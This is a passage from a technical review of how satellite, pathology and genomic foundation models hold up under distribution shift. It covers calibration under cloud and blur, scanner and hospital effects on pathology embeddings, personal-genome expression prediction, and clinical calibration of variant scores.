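On undamaged images, the satellite-trained encoders were as accurate and as well calibrated as the other group. On damaged images, they had the larger calibration error in all 15 combinations of cause and severity, and almost every model in both groups was overconfident. The choice of bands does not explain the gap. On the two data sets where every encoder received the same three colour bands, the calibration error at cloud severity 3 was 0.44 for the satellite-trained encoders and 0.25 for the other group.

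Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable, because complete cloud cover may hide the ground and leave even a human expert unable to label the image. But an expert would say so, whereas these models still gave answers with high confidence. An agency can work around a model much more easily if its confidence falls in bad weather than if it stays high when the answers are wrong.

Results on undamaged images were a poor guide to which models would cope with damaged ones. Between undamaged images and cloud severity 3, Kendall's τ was 0.39 for the accuracy ranking, so about 70% of pairs of models kept their order. For the calibration ranking, τ was 0.07, so about 53% of pairs kept their order, close to the 50% expected by chance. Sixteen models are too few to estimate any single τ precisely, but the agreement weakened with severity for all three causes of damage. Swin-Tiny, a small network trained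 on photographs, had the highest calibration error of the 16 on undamaged images (0.064) and the lowest at cloud severity 3 (0.09). TerraMind's calibration error rose from 0.027 to 0.51.

The calibration rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5 agreed with a τ of 0.72, so an agency could have learned a good deal about heavy cloud from one test under moderate cloud. It would have learned less about blur, where Swin-Tiny fell to the middle of the ranking. The agency would also have to check accuracy, because a model that is 10% confident and right 10% of the time is perfectly calibrated but produces unusable maps.

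In segmentation, the task a flood agency needs, sensor noise left both rankings with little relation to their original order. For calibration, τ had fallen to about 0.05 by severity 3, and for IoU it stayed between −0.05 and 0.20 from severity 2 onwards. At severity 5, the calibration error of satellite-trained encoders was on average 8.3 times its value on undamaged images, compared with 7.3 times for photograph-trained encoders. Under blur, the factors were 4.8 and 3.5.

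In a separate test, Lehmann and colleagues left the images undamaged and trained the classification probes on 1% of the data instead of 75%. The accuracy ranking stayed fairly stable (τ = 0.75), but the calibration ranking did not (τ = 0.28). An agency with few labels could therefore learn little from published calibration figures, which are rare anyway. The team searched 152 papers on satellite foundation models and found no calibration metrics.

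### A possible cause of the overconfidence

Lehmann and colleagues suspect that satellite-trained encoders respond too little when an image gets worse. They measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of images is arranged in embedding space before and after damage. A value of 1 means the arrangement is the same apart from rotation and rescaling. Averaged over all conditions, CKA was about 0.82 for satellite-trained encoders and 0.61 for photograph-trained ones. If the arrangement stays nearly the same, there is little change in the embeddings to lower the probe's confidence.

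The arrangement of the embeddings can survive while accuracy collapses because CKA depends mostly on the directions in which embeddings vary most. Damage can erase small differences that the probe relies on while leaving the large ones intact. The satellite-trained encoders concentrated their variation in fewer directions, about 13 compared with 31 for the other group. In the satellite-trained group, 14% of test images both had embeddings that moved further than the median and received a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence, compared with 6% in the other group.

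This evidence is correlational. Across encoders, higher CKA went with a larger rise in calibration error in all 15 conditions. The median correlation was 0.39, and six of the correlations were statistically significant. But the conditions share the same encoders, so the 15 results are not independent. Panopticon is a clear exception, with the lowest share of confident errors in the study (about 3%) despite a CKA of 0.79.

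The two groups also differ in network design, size and training recipe. Developers of photograph models often blur and recolour images during pretraining, while developers of satellite models mostly crop, flip or partly hide them. The photograph models may therefore be more robust because they were trained on similar distortions. A lack of cloudy images in satellite pretraining is a less likely cause, because the gap also appears under blur and noise.

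Mocharla and Patel (2026), in *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals*, show that the pretraining method alone can change the geometry of embeddings. They pretrained three copies of one network design on the same satellite images, each with a different method. They then measured how evenly the embeddings spread information across their dimensions. One method scored 0.36 and the other two about 0.1, although all three performed similarly on benchmarks. They did not test the models on damaged images, so nobody yet knows which geometry holds up best. Finding out would require pretraining the same network with the same recipe, once on satellite images and once on photographs.

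### Attempts to repair the confidence

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct overconfidence. A classifier computes a score z for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by one number, T:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

If two answers score 3 and 1, the first gets a probability of 88% when T is 1 and 73% when T is 2. Changing T doesn't change the order of the answers, so accuracy stays the same.

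Lehmann and colleagues chose T for each model on 400 undamaged images, as a developer would before deploying a model. With this T, the average ECE of the satellite-trained encoders at cloud severity 3 went from 0.400 to 0.403. The models were already close to calibrated on clear images, so the procedure was unlikely to produce the large T they needed under cloud. A developer could choose T on cloudy images instead, but would need labels for them, and a T suited to heavy cloud would make the model underconfident on clear images.

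An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, which lowers confidence on difficult inputs if the models disagree about them. The ensemble tested here combined five probes with different random starts. It helped some encoders noticeably. For the base version of OlmoEarth, it cut the ECE at cloud severity 3 by 0.09, from 0.44. For Prithvi, it cut the ECE by 0.03 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.03 at severity 5. All five probes used the same embeddings, so they could hardly disagree about information the embeddings did not contain. An ensemble of different encoders might do better, but it would take several times the compute, and the study did not include one.

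A Gaussian-process probe replaces the single set of probe weights with a probability distribution over functions that fit the training data. Its confidence should fall where those functions disagree. It roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud, but tripled it on undamaged images, from 0.036 to 0.108. An agency that flies its survey aircraft mainly on cloudy days might accept that tradeoff, but most others would get worse-calibrated probabilities on ordinary days. The probe was also hard to train, and the first version gave unstable results for several encoders.

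The last remedy was abstention, in which the model passes its least confident cases to a person. Lehmann and colleagues removed the least confident 10% of predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. The gain disappeared as severity rose, and accuracy got slightly worse for a few encoders. But this measure leaves little room for improvement when accuracy is low. If a model is right 34% of the time, removing 10% of the cases can raise accuracy to 38% at most, even if every removed case was an error.

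Their second measure avoids that problem by considering every possible share of abstentions. It compares the model's ordering of its cases by confidence with a perfect ordering, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A score of 0 means the two are equally good. The average score rose from 0.038 on undamaged images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5. A random ordering would score roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at those three levels of accuracy. Confidence therefore still carried some information under moderate cloud, but rather little under complete cloud. This makes it too weak a guide for an agency to use in choosing which of the model's maps to check.

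*SHRUG-FM* (Cohrs, Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues, 2025) bases the decision to abstain on the model's own confidence and on how unusual the location's physical conditions and the image's embedding are. The paper applies this method to floods, burn scars and landslides. Such checks are mainly for monitoring models in service.

### More kinds of damage

Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, used a wider range of damage on detailed optical images, with 12 types at five severities and six tasks. The types include haze, compression, missing strips of data, rotation and changes of scale. They measured accuracy but not calibration. Some of their results, averaged over all the damage, were:

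| Model | Pretraining | Scene classification, undamaged → damaged | Segmentation (IoU), undamaged → damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatMAE++ | Filling in hidden patches | 91.4 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 54.0 |
| Scale-MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 75.8 → 50.3 | 68.9 → 60.0 |
| RemoteCLIP, large | Matching images to captions | 95.5 → 90.3 | 56.7 → 50.3 |
| GeoRSCLIP, large | Matching images to captions | 97.4 → 91.8 | 56.8 → 49.0 |

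In scene classification, models trained to match images with captions lost about 5 points, and those trained to fill in hidden patches lost around 25. Li and colleagues suggest that captions teach a model what a scene contains, while filling in patches makes it rely on fine detail that image damage destroys. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data, and nobody has varied the captions alone.

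For mapping, the same table supports the opposite choice. The patch-filling models lost slightly more in segmentation, but they scored so much higher on undamaged images that Scale-MAE, at 60.0 on damaged images, still beat both caption-trained models' undamaged scores. An agency that chose the model with the smallest drop would have got worse maps in every condition. The larger GeoRSCLIP lost less than the smaller one in classification (5.6 points against 8.3) but more in segmentation (7.8 against 5.2).

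A very small drop in score can be a warning sign. LHRS-Bot, which answers written questions about images, scored 35.72% on undamaged images and exactly the same under seven of nine kinds of damage. Unless the table contains an error, the model's answers can hardly have depended on the images.

### Where artificial damage misleads

Testers assign severity grades, and the same grade may correspond to quite different physical conditions. Lehmann and colleagues point out that the same blur covers different distances on the ground in different data sets. A strip of 21 pixels is 4.2 metres long in an aerial image with 20-centimetre pixels and 210 metres long in a Sentinel-2 image with 10-metre pixels. Lehmann and colleagues also set cloud thickness separately for each data set. The statement "the model tolerates severity 2" is therefore of little use in an acceptance test. An agency could compare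 the test with its own weather records if the grade were replaced by the share of cloud cover and the cloud thickness.

*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach in medicine. Laboratories dye tissue with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and the strength and shade of the dyes vary between laboratories. The protocol selects measured reference staining conditions, then shifts the staining in images towards them, so a tester can link a fall in performance to a staining difference that occurs in practice.

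Artificial damage also changes one thing at a time, whereas a real rainy season brings more cloud, greener fields and browner rivers together. Lehmann and colleagues kept the encoders' weights frozen, so their results may not hold for a fully fine-tuned model.

*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight satellite foundation models on real changes in data. It paired data sets for the same task that came from different sources, periods, places or sensors, and covered 11 tasks and five types of shift. The models did about 20% worse on the unfamiliar data set in each pair, regardless of their design, size, pretraining or fine-tuning. General-purpose image models and networks trained from scratch declined by about as much. With full fine-tuning, each of the three best models came first on only one or two types of shift.

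As in the artificial tests, satellite pretraining gave no visible protection. These results also make it unlikely that fine-tuning would have restored the accuracy of Lehmann's frozen encoders, though Doerksen and Kerner did not measure calibration. However, a tester who compares two real data sets cannot determine which difference between them lowered performance. Two sources may define a class differently, as the two flood references did, and part of the 20% could come from such disagreements.

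Average scores don't predict how a model will do in a single case either. Prithvi scored about 45% below its benchmark result on the new floods described earlier, although the reference map also changed. *MMEarth-Bench* (2026), which has five environmental tasks with data from around the world, reports that pretraining tends to make models more robust when labels are few, but the models still transfer poorly to new regions.

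### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue on glass slides, and hospitals now scan many of these slides into very large images. Pathology foundation models turn small tiles of these images into embeddings. Each tile shows the laboratory's dyes and the scanner's colours as well as the tissue, and a model can learn to recognise any of the three.

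In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen compared how strongly shared biology, such as cancer type, and a shared hospital influence which tiles are nearest to each other in embedding space. Their robustness index is above 1 when biology has more influence. Only one of ten models scored above 1, and only slightly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) identifies that model as Virchow2 and adds that a classifier could predict the hospital from the other nine models' embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy.

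An embedding that reveals which hospital a slide came from does harm only if the probe uses that information, which is a risk when hospital and disease are correlated in the training data. Suppose hospital A supplies 900 cancerous slides and 100 healthy ones, and hospital B supplies the reverse. A probe that predicts cancer from the hospital alone will be right 90% of the time on the training slides and on any test set with the same mix, but only 50% of the time if half of the next patients at each hospital have cancer.

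De Jong and colleagues found signs of this in classifiers built on the models, whose errors came specifically from tiles of other classes from the same hospital. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in every model. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a case in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy ones.

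Averages can hide such cases. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) computes a separate margin for each sample, which is negative when technical similarity outweighs biological similarity. Every tile encoder it covers had some samples with negative margins, even those whose typical margin was well above zero.

### One slide on five scanners

Hospitals differ in their patients, dyes and scanners. To isolate the effect of the scanner, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned the same 384 breast cancer slides, all from one Stockholm hospital, on five machines. Any difference between two scans of a slide had to come from the scanning. Two of the machines were the same scanner model, which gave the team a control.

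The study compared 14 frozen encoders, 13 of them pathology models and one an older network trained on photographs. One test took a slide's embedding from one scanner and found the nearest embedding among all the slides from another. On the hardest pair of scanners the study describes, the nearest embedding came from the same slide 81.8% of the time for CONCHv1.5 and 25.8% for Phikon-v2. On the two identical scanners, every encoder almost always matched the same slide.

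A small average distance between scans of the same slide is not enough to show that a model is robust. The photograph-trained network had a smaller distance than any pathology model, but it placed all slides close together, whatever was on them, and did badly at finding the same slide again. Like the satellite embeddings that barely moved under cloud, its embeddings were stable partly because they captured little of what the images showed.

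The team then trained classifiers on slides from an American cancer archive to predict a tumour's grade and whether it carried each of three common markers, and applied them to the Stockholm scans. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUC stayed similar across scanners for most tasks, but the predicted probabilities shifted.

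Suppose a model gives three patients probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 from one scanner's images, and 0.42, 0.57 and 0.72 from another's. The order is the same, so AUC is the same, but a threshold of 0.5 flags one patient with the first scanner and two with the second. The study found shifts of this kind for most pairs of scanners. Agreement between diagnoses from the five scanners, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on one marker to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on another. A hospital that validates a model by AUC alone could therefore replace its scanner and get the same score on a repeat test, even though different patients would be sent for treatment.

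The slides came from one hospital and one type of cancer, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Radiologists would find the design hard to copy. A laboratory can scan the same slide repeatedly, but scanning a patient on five CT machines means five doses of radiation. So studies of CT or X-ray models usually have to compare different patients on different machines, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the machine from those of the disease.

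### What held up better

CONCH and its successor CONCHv1.5 were the most consistent across scanners on most measures. Both learned from images paired with captions, as did the more robust classifiers in REOBench. CONCHv1.5's developers started from the weights of UNI, a model trained on images alone that was among the worst for distance between scans. The later training with captions probably helped, though the new images used in that training may also have contributed. Neither CONCH model was among the most accurate in predicting grade and markers, but the confidence intervals of the leading models overlapped, so the extra consistency may come with only a small loss of accuracy.

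H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate the larger H-Optimus-0, gave more consistent diagnoses than the larger model, though its probabilities still shifted between scanners. Size and age were generally poor predictors of robustness. Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million slides, was about as sensitive to the scanner as its predecessor, and CTransPath, from 2022, gave more consistent diagnoses than many newer models. Virchow2 was also the only model to pass the hospital test of de Jong and colleagues, so robustness to hospital differences does not guarantee robustness to scanner differences. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, however, Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness to hospital differences. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports the best robustness yet for its own family of models, in a comparison by their developers.

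Others have tried to correct existing models. Kömen and colleagues standardised the colours of the images and adjusted the embeddings to remove differences between hospitals, which considerably reduced diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) trains a classifier to predict a mutation in lung cancer, with an added objective that favours consistent results across scanners. The classifier generalised better to other scanners and predicted the mutation at least as well as before. The method needs slides from several scanners, and Thiringer and colleagues note that it leaves the foundation model's embeddings unchanged.

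A simpler option is to include a few slides with different staining in the training set. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found several foundation models fairly robust, especially when the training set included such slides.

*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) leaves the encoder frozen and estimates the scanner's effect on one region of a slide from the slide's other regions. The method first learns from slides scanned on more than one machine, but then needs only one scan of each new slide. It brought embeddings from different scanners 16% to 39% closer together. Closer embeddings do not necessarily mean more consistent diagnoses, since the photograph-trained network in the Stockholm study had the closest embeddings of all.

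A hospital about to change scanners can check for the problem without any new diagnoses. It can put a few hundred old slides through both machines, plot one set of probabilities against the other and count how many patients move from one side of the threshold to the other. If the new scanner shifts the probabilities steadily in one direction, a new threshold may be enough, but choosing it requires slides with known diagnoses. A flood agency can run the same comparison when two satellites photograph a district within hours of each other, as long as the water has not moved much in between.

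## Genomic and sensor models outside their training conditions

A tester can add artificial cloud to a satellite image of a flood without changing where the flood is. DNA sequences are harder to corrupt in this way, because changing the letters may also change the correct answer. A genomic model usually ends up outside its training conditions because someone applies it to a new species, person or cell type, or to a sequence designed in a laboratory.

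Genomic models have three main uses. Some classify a stretch of DNA, for example as a promoter or not. Others predict gene expression, which is roughly how much RNA a cell makes from a gene. Many can also score a variant, usually by comparing their output for a sequence with and without the changed letters.

### Rankings that depend on the task

*GENEB*, the benchmark behind some of the tokenization results above, covers 40 genomic foundation models and 100 classification tasks in 13 categories. It freezes every encoder, trains a simple probe on the embeddings and averages the results of five runs. It scores models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. If a task has two equally common classes and the model does equally well on both, the MCC is twice the accuracy, minus 1.

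The average score was 0.488 with the full training data, 0.253 with ten examples and 0.106 with one. On a balanced task, those scores would mean accuracies of about 74%, 63% and 55%. With one example, the score on promoter tasks was still 39% of its full-data value, but the score on virus tasks fell to 0.027, close to guessing.

The best model depended on the category and on the amount of data:

| Category | Best with full data | Best with ten examples |
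|---|---|---|
| DNA that codes for protein or doesn't | GENERator-Eukaryote-3B (0.904) | MutBERT (0.748) |
| Chromatin accessibility (whether proteins can reach the DNA) | GENERator-Eukaryote-3B (0.728) | GENA-LM-Large (0.567) |
| Mouse enhancers (DNA that raises a gene's activity) | Omni-DNA-1B (0.675) | SPACE (0.379) |
| Splice sites (where the cell cuts and rejoins RNA) | NT-2.5B-MS (0.652) | LucaOne (0.298) |
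| Viruses | GenomeOcean-4B (0.697) | GenomeOcean-4B (0.377) |

In 8 of the 13 categories, the model that scored best with full data did not score best with ten examples. Evo-1 had the smallest drop in score of all 40 models, but only because its full-data score was already so low.

Larger models tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.573 between size and average score. Still, among the 36 models whose pretraining suited the tasks, a model beat one at least five times its size in 25 cases.

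The species in the pretraining data also mattered. *GENEB* includes two comparisons between DNABERT-S, which was pretrained on microbes, and models with the same type of network and tokenization that were pretrained on a wider range of species. DNABERT-S scored 0.084 lower on average and 0.222 lower on splice sites. The splice-site gap makes biological sense because bacterial genes rarely contain splice sites like those in human genes. But both comparisons use the same microbial model, so some of the gap could come from other features of DNABERT-S.

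Evo-1 was trained on bacteria and similar organisms, but 12 of the 13 categories concern eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Its low overall rank is therefore not a good reason for a microbiologist to reject it. All the scores come from frozen encoders, and fine-tuning might change the order.

### Why held-out regions are a weak test

Developers of models that predict gene activity usually train them on a reference genome, a single sequence that stands for the whole species. They hold out some regions or chromosomes for testing. In their review of these models, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain why a good result on the held-out sequences may not carry over to other uses.

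The reference genome has only one version of each gene. A model can learn from it what very active genes tend to have in common and use this to predict the activity of a gene it has never seen. It never sees two versions of the same gene that differ by one letter, so nothing in training directly teaches it what that letter does. The held-out regions have the same limitation. (They may also contain close relatives of the training sequences, a problem that the next section takes up.)

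Designed sequences are further still from the training data. There are about 10^120 possible sequences of 200 letters, but the human genome has only about 3 billion positions where one could start. Evolution produced these natural sequences, so they are far from a random sample of what a laboratory might build. Nagai and colleagues class both personal variants and designed sequences as covariate shift, with designed sequences as the most extreme case.

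Most of these models cannot account for the concept shift that a new cell type brings, because their only input is DNA. Training on many cell types at once helps with coverage, but a model can score well overall by predicting the many genes that behave alike in nearly all cells. Nagai and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for the genes whose activity differs between cell types.

Changing the laboratory method causes another problem, because two methods can measure the same activity and give systematically different numbers. A model trained on one may then look poor when tested against the other. Nagai and colleagues call this label shift, using the term more loosely than it was defined earlier. A tester has to check how well the two methods agree before attributing a poor result to the model.

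Experiments that edit DNA and measure the effect would give better training and test data. So far, researchers can test many edits close together at only a few places in the genome. Fine-tuning a model on data from those places can improve its predictions there but make them worse elsewhere.

### Predicting differences between people

The most direct test of whether a model can predict the effects of variants is to give it the genomes of real people. In *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023) tested four models this way, using 421 people and 3,259 genes. They chose genes for which earlier work had linked nearby variants to differences in activity, so there was something to predict. They inserted each person's single-letter variants into the reference sequence, ran the models and compared the predictions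 with gene activity measured in that person's blood-derived cells.

The same predictions were scored across genes within each person and across people for each gene. Suppose gene A has a measured activity of 100 in one person and 104 in another, and gene B has 10 and 9. A model predicts 98 and 95 for gene A, and 12 and 13 for gene B. It correctly puts gene A far above gene B in each person, but for both genes it gets the direction of the difference between the two people wrong.

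Enformer, the best of the four models, had an average correlation of 0.55 across genes within a person, but the correlations for individual genes across people centred on zero. Some genes had strongly positive correlations and others strongly negative ones, which suggests that the model often identified an important variant but predicted the wrong direction for its effect. Correlations were no more likely to have the right sign for genes with strong known variants. The four models often predicted different directions, and averaging their predictions helped only slightly.

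Simple linear models did much better. Huang and colleagues fitted one for each gene, using only how many copies of each nearby variant a person carried. The stretch of DNA that Enformer takes as input therefore contained the information needed for better predictions. A second evaluation, *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, used data from 839 people in another study and also found that models failed to predict the direction of variant effects.

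The linear models also have a limit, since they cannot make predictions for a gene or variant missing from their training data. This is the main reason to want a sequence model, as *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* points out for rare and newly arisen variants.

In *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) fine-tuned Enformer on personal genomes and blood measurements from 670 people, keeping some aside for testing. For most of about 300 genes, the new model, Variformer, predicted expression differences between unseen people about as well as linear models did. Its predicted direction of effect matched theirs for 97.4% of the more heavily weighted variants, compared with 60.2% for the original Enformer. Models trained on brain samples from one study also worked well on people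 from another.

But the improvement did not extend to genes left out of the fine-tuning. There Variformer explained about as much of the variation between people as the original Enformer, and much less than models trained directly on those genes. Increasing the number of training genes to about 11,000 made no difference. The choice of what to hold out therefore decides what a test can show:

| Held out from training | What a good score shows |
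|---|---|
| Genes | The model can tell active genes from quiet ones |
| People | The model can use variants at genes it has studied, as a linear model can |
| Genes and people | The model has learned rules about variants that carry over to new genes |

*BEND 2.0* (2026) reports the same split in a simpler setting, with linear models that read the raw DNA of 729 people. As a control, its developers shuffled the genomes among people from the same population. At genes seen in training, using the correct genome instead of a shuffled one raised the correlation by 0.036 to 0.062, depending on how much DNA the model read. There was no clear gain at unseen gene regions. Since these were not foundation models, the difficulty probably lies partly in the data. People's genomes differ little from the reference, and neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so even hundreds of people provide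 few independent examples of variation in each gene.

Personal data can still help with other tasks. He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, found that matching each training measurement to its donor's genome improved predictions of variant effects. The benefit remained after fine-tuning on cell types absent from the original training data.

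### AlphaGenome and Evo 2

AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA as input, about five times as many as Enformer. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on variants that earlier studies had linked to gene activity. AlphaGenome separated variants that raise activity from those that lower it with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi, the previous best model. When each model's score threshold is set so that 90% of the predicted directions are correct, AlphaGenome gives predictions for 41% of the variants and Borzoi for 19%. Withholding predictions below the threshold is useful, but a laboratory working with other tissues would have to check the 90% accuracy again.

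AlphaGenome predicted the direction of a variant's effect better than its size. Its scores for 17,675 single-letter variants had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects, but the correlation was only 0.10 when Avsec and colleagues ignored the signs and compared sizes alone. They also describe differences between cell types as a remaining challenge.

Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, repeated the personal-genome test with 300 genes in up to 50 tissues. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with measured differences between people in 2,459 combinations of gene and tissue and negatively in 971, so the sign was right 72% of the time. Enformer's was right 45% of the time, no better than chance. Shen deliberately included genes whose activity is almost unpredictable from DNA. The sign is close to random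 for any model on these genes, so 72% may understate AlphaGenome's performance on the rest. Overall, AlphaGenome still did worse than linear models and random forests trained on data from individual people.

Evo 2 learned only to predict the next letter of DNA, without measurements of gene activity. To score a variant, a user subtracts the model's log-likelihood for the original sequence from its log-likelihood for the altered one. A strongly negative score means the model rates the altered sequence as much less likely than the original, and such variants are more often harmful. This method works for insertions and deletions as well as single-letter changes. *Computational Characterization of Pathogenic LMNA Missense Variants* reports that, in earlier benchmarks, Evo 2 outperformed established tools on insertions, deletions and similar changes in protein-coding DNA, but was only competitive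 with them on single-letter changes.

*Beyond the Black Box* compares several tools on variants of ACVRL1, a gene linked to a blood vessel disorder. On 39 variants, Evo 2 had an AUC of 0.708, and AlphaMissense, a model built to score protein changes, had 0.935. Only 11 of the 39 were harmless, so a single harmless variant could move an AUC by up to 0.09. The gap is large enough to suggest that AlphaMissense is the better choice for this gene, but 39 variants cannot establish a general ranking.

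### From a variant score to clinical evidence

A good ranking of variants is not enough for a laboratory reporting to a patient, which needs to know how likely it is that one particular variant causes disease. For missense variants, which change one amino acid in a protein, the standard method comes from Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*. (ClinGen is a programme that sets standards for interpreting genetic variants.) It uses Bayes' rule:

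$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \mathrm{LR} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here π is the probability that the variant is harmful before anyone looks at the score, and P is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio, LR, is how common such a score is among harmful variants divided by how common it is among harmless ones. Pejaver and colleagues estimated π at 4.41% for rare missense variants in disease genes, which gives prior odds of 0.0441/0.9559, or 0.0461. They then defined four grades of evidence:

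| Grade | Minimum likelihood ratio | Probability of harm from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.406 | 10% |
| Moderate | 5.790 | 21% |
| Strong | 33.53 | 61% |
| Very strong | 1,124 | 98% |

Each ratio is the square of the one above it, so two supporting pieces of evidence count as much as one moderate piece.

Suppose a patient's variant scores 0.94 on REVEL, a widely used tool that combines the outputs of several others. A score of 0.932 or higher counts as strong evidence, which multiplies the prior odds of 0.0461 by at least 33.53. The posterior odds are then at least 1.55, a probability of 1.55/2.55, or 61%. Clinical guidelines require 90% before a laboratory calls a variant likely pathogenic, so strong evidence from a computer is not enough on its own. If the laboratory also has one moderate piece of evidence from another source, the odds rise to 1.55 × 5.79 = 8.97,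 a probability of about 90%.

Multiplying this way assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Combining two tools that rely on comparisons between species would largely count the same evidence twice. Pejaver and colleagues recommend using one tool and choosing it before seeing its results.

To set the thresholds, the team took 11,834 variants from ClinVar, a public archive of variants that laboratories have classified. They removed variants known to have been in a tool's training data. For each possible score, they estimated the likelihood ratio from variants with similar scores, correcting for harmful variants being more common in ClinVar than in the population. A score received a grade only if the lower end of the confidence interval met the grade's requirement at that score and at every higher one. They then checked the thresholds on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar the following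 year. The check confirmed the strong grade for every tool that had reached it.

The thresholds differ between tools because the scores have no common scale. A score of 0.80 is moderate evidence of harm if it comes from REVEL, supporting evidence if it comes from MutPred2, and no evidence either way if it comes from PolyPhen-2. Many users of CADD, another popular tool, treated variants scoring above its recommended cut-off of 20 as damaging. Pejaver and colleagues found that a score of 20 had a likelihood ratio of only 0.157, which makes it moderate evidence that a variant is harmless.

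The prior probability also affects the grades. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* uses a prior of 10% and sets the very strong grade at a ratio of 350 instead of 1,124, so strong evidence needs a ratio of about 18.7. If a laboratory applied that threshold for strong evidence to variants with a 4.41% prior, a variant at the threshold would have a 46% chance of being harmful instead of 61%.

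Some laboratories worried that the new thresholds would produce strong evidence too often. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* reports a median of one strong result per person in the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases, which is a manageable number to review.

A single threshold for all genes can still be wrong for many of them. In *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) estimated the prior probability that a variant is harmful separately for each of 648 genes. The estimates ranged from nearly 0% to 32.2%. A variant with a likelihood ratio of 33.53 has a 94% chance of being harmful if the prior is 32.2%, but a 25% chance if the prior is 1%.

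The likelihood ratio for a given score also varies between genes. For MSH2, a gene linked to inherited cancer, REVEL's general thresholds gave evidence in the correct direction for 53% of known variants. Thresholds fitted to the gene raised this to 93%. Across the 101 genes that the team could calibrate for REVEL, gene-specific thresholds did better than the general ones in 65 and tied in 10. For AlphaMissense, they also did better more often than worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

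Most genes have too few known variants to calibrate a tool's scores for each gene separately. Chen, Fayer and colleagues did so for 132 genes, about 3% of disease genes. For another 2,637, they pooled variants from parts of proteins where the tool's scores have a similar distribution. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* sets AlphaMissense thresholds specifically for BRCA1, a well-studied gene. Scores of 0.65 or below count as evidence that a variant is harmless, and scores of 0.75 or above count as evidence that it is harmful, which leaves only 5% of the variants without evidence either way. Anyone using these thresholds for another gene would need to check them on that gene first.

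### A test with its rules fixed in advance

The National Academies' advice to declare acceptance criteria in advance also applies to comparisons of models. Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, show how to follow it. They tested Geneformer, scGPT and UCE, three models pretrained on gene activity in single cells. The task was to predict how strongly a cell responds when researchers turn down one gene, using data from two human cell lines, RPE1 and K562.

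Before opening the test data, the study fixed the labels, the training and test split, five random seeds and the rule for interpreting the results. No targeted gene appeared in more than one set. The study also recorded digital fingerprints of the K562 labels and data split so that any later change would be detectable, and ran the final test once for each cell line.

The test compared each model's embeddings with three alternatives. The first was a baseline that used the measured changes in gene activity directly. The second replaced the embeddings with random numbers of the same length, to show how much a network could gain from extra inputs alone. The third shuffled the embeddings among the cases. If shuffled embeddings had done nearly as well as the real ones, the test would have been invalid under the rule.

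The score was R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. For a "strong" result, a model had to beat the baseline by more than 0.020 on average and by at least 0.020 in four of the five runs, and also clearly beat the random numbers.

| Model | Gain over baseline, RPE1 | Runs that passed | Gain over baseline, K562 | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | +0.005 | 1 of 5 | +0.029 | 3 of 5 |
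| scGPT | −0.019 | 1 of 5 | −0.022 | 0 of 5 |
| UCE | −0.005 | 1 of 5 | −0.079 | 0 of 5 |

No model achieved a strong result, which is consistent with the earlier comparisons of single-cell models and simple baselines. Geneformer's average gain on K562 exceeded the required margin, and its confidence interval excluded zero. Without a fixed rule, it would have been easy to report that as a success. All three models beat the random numbers by a wide margin, so their embeddings contain relevant information, but the baseline already had most of it.

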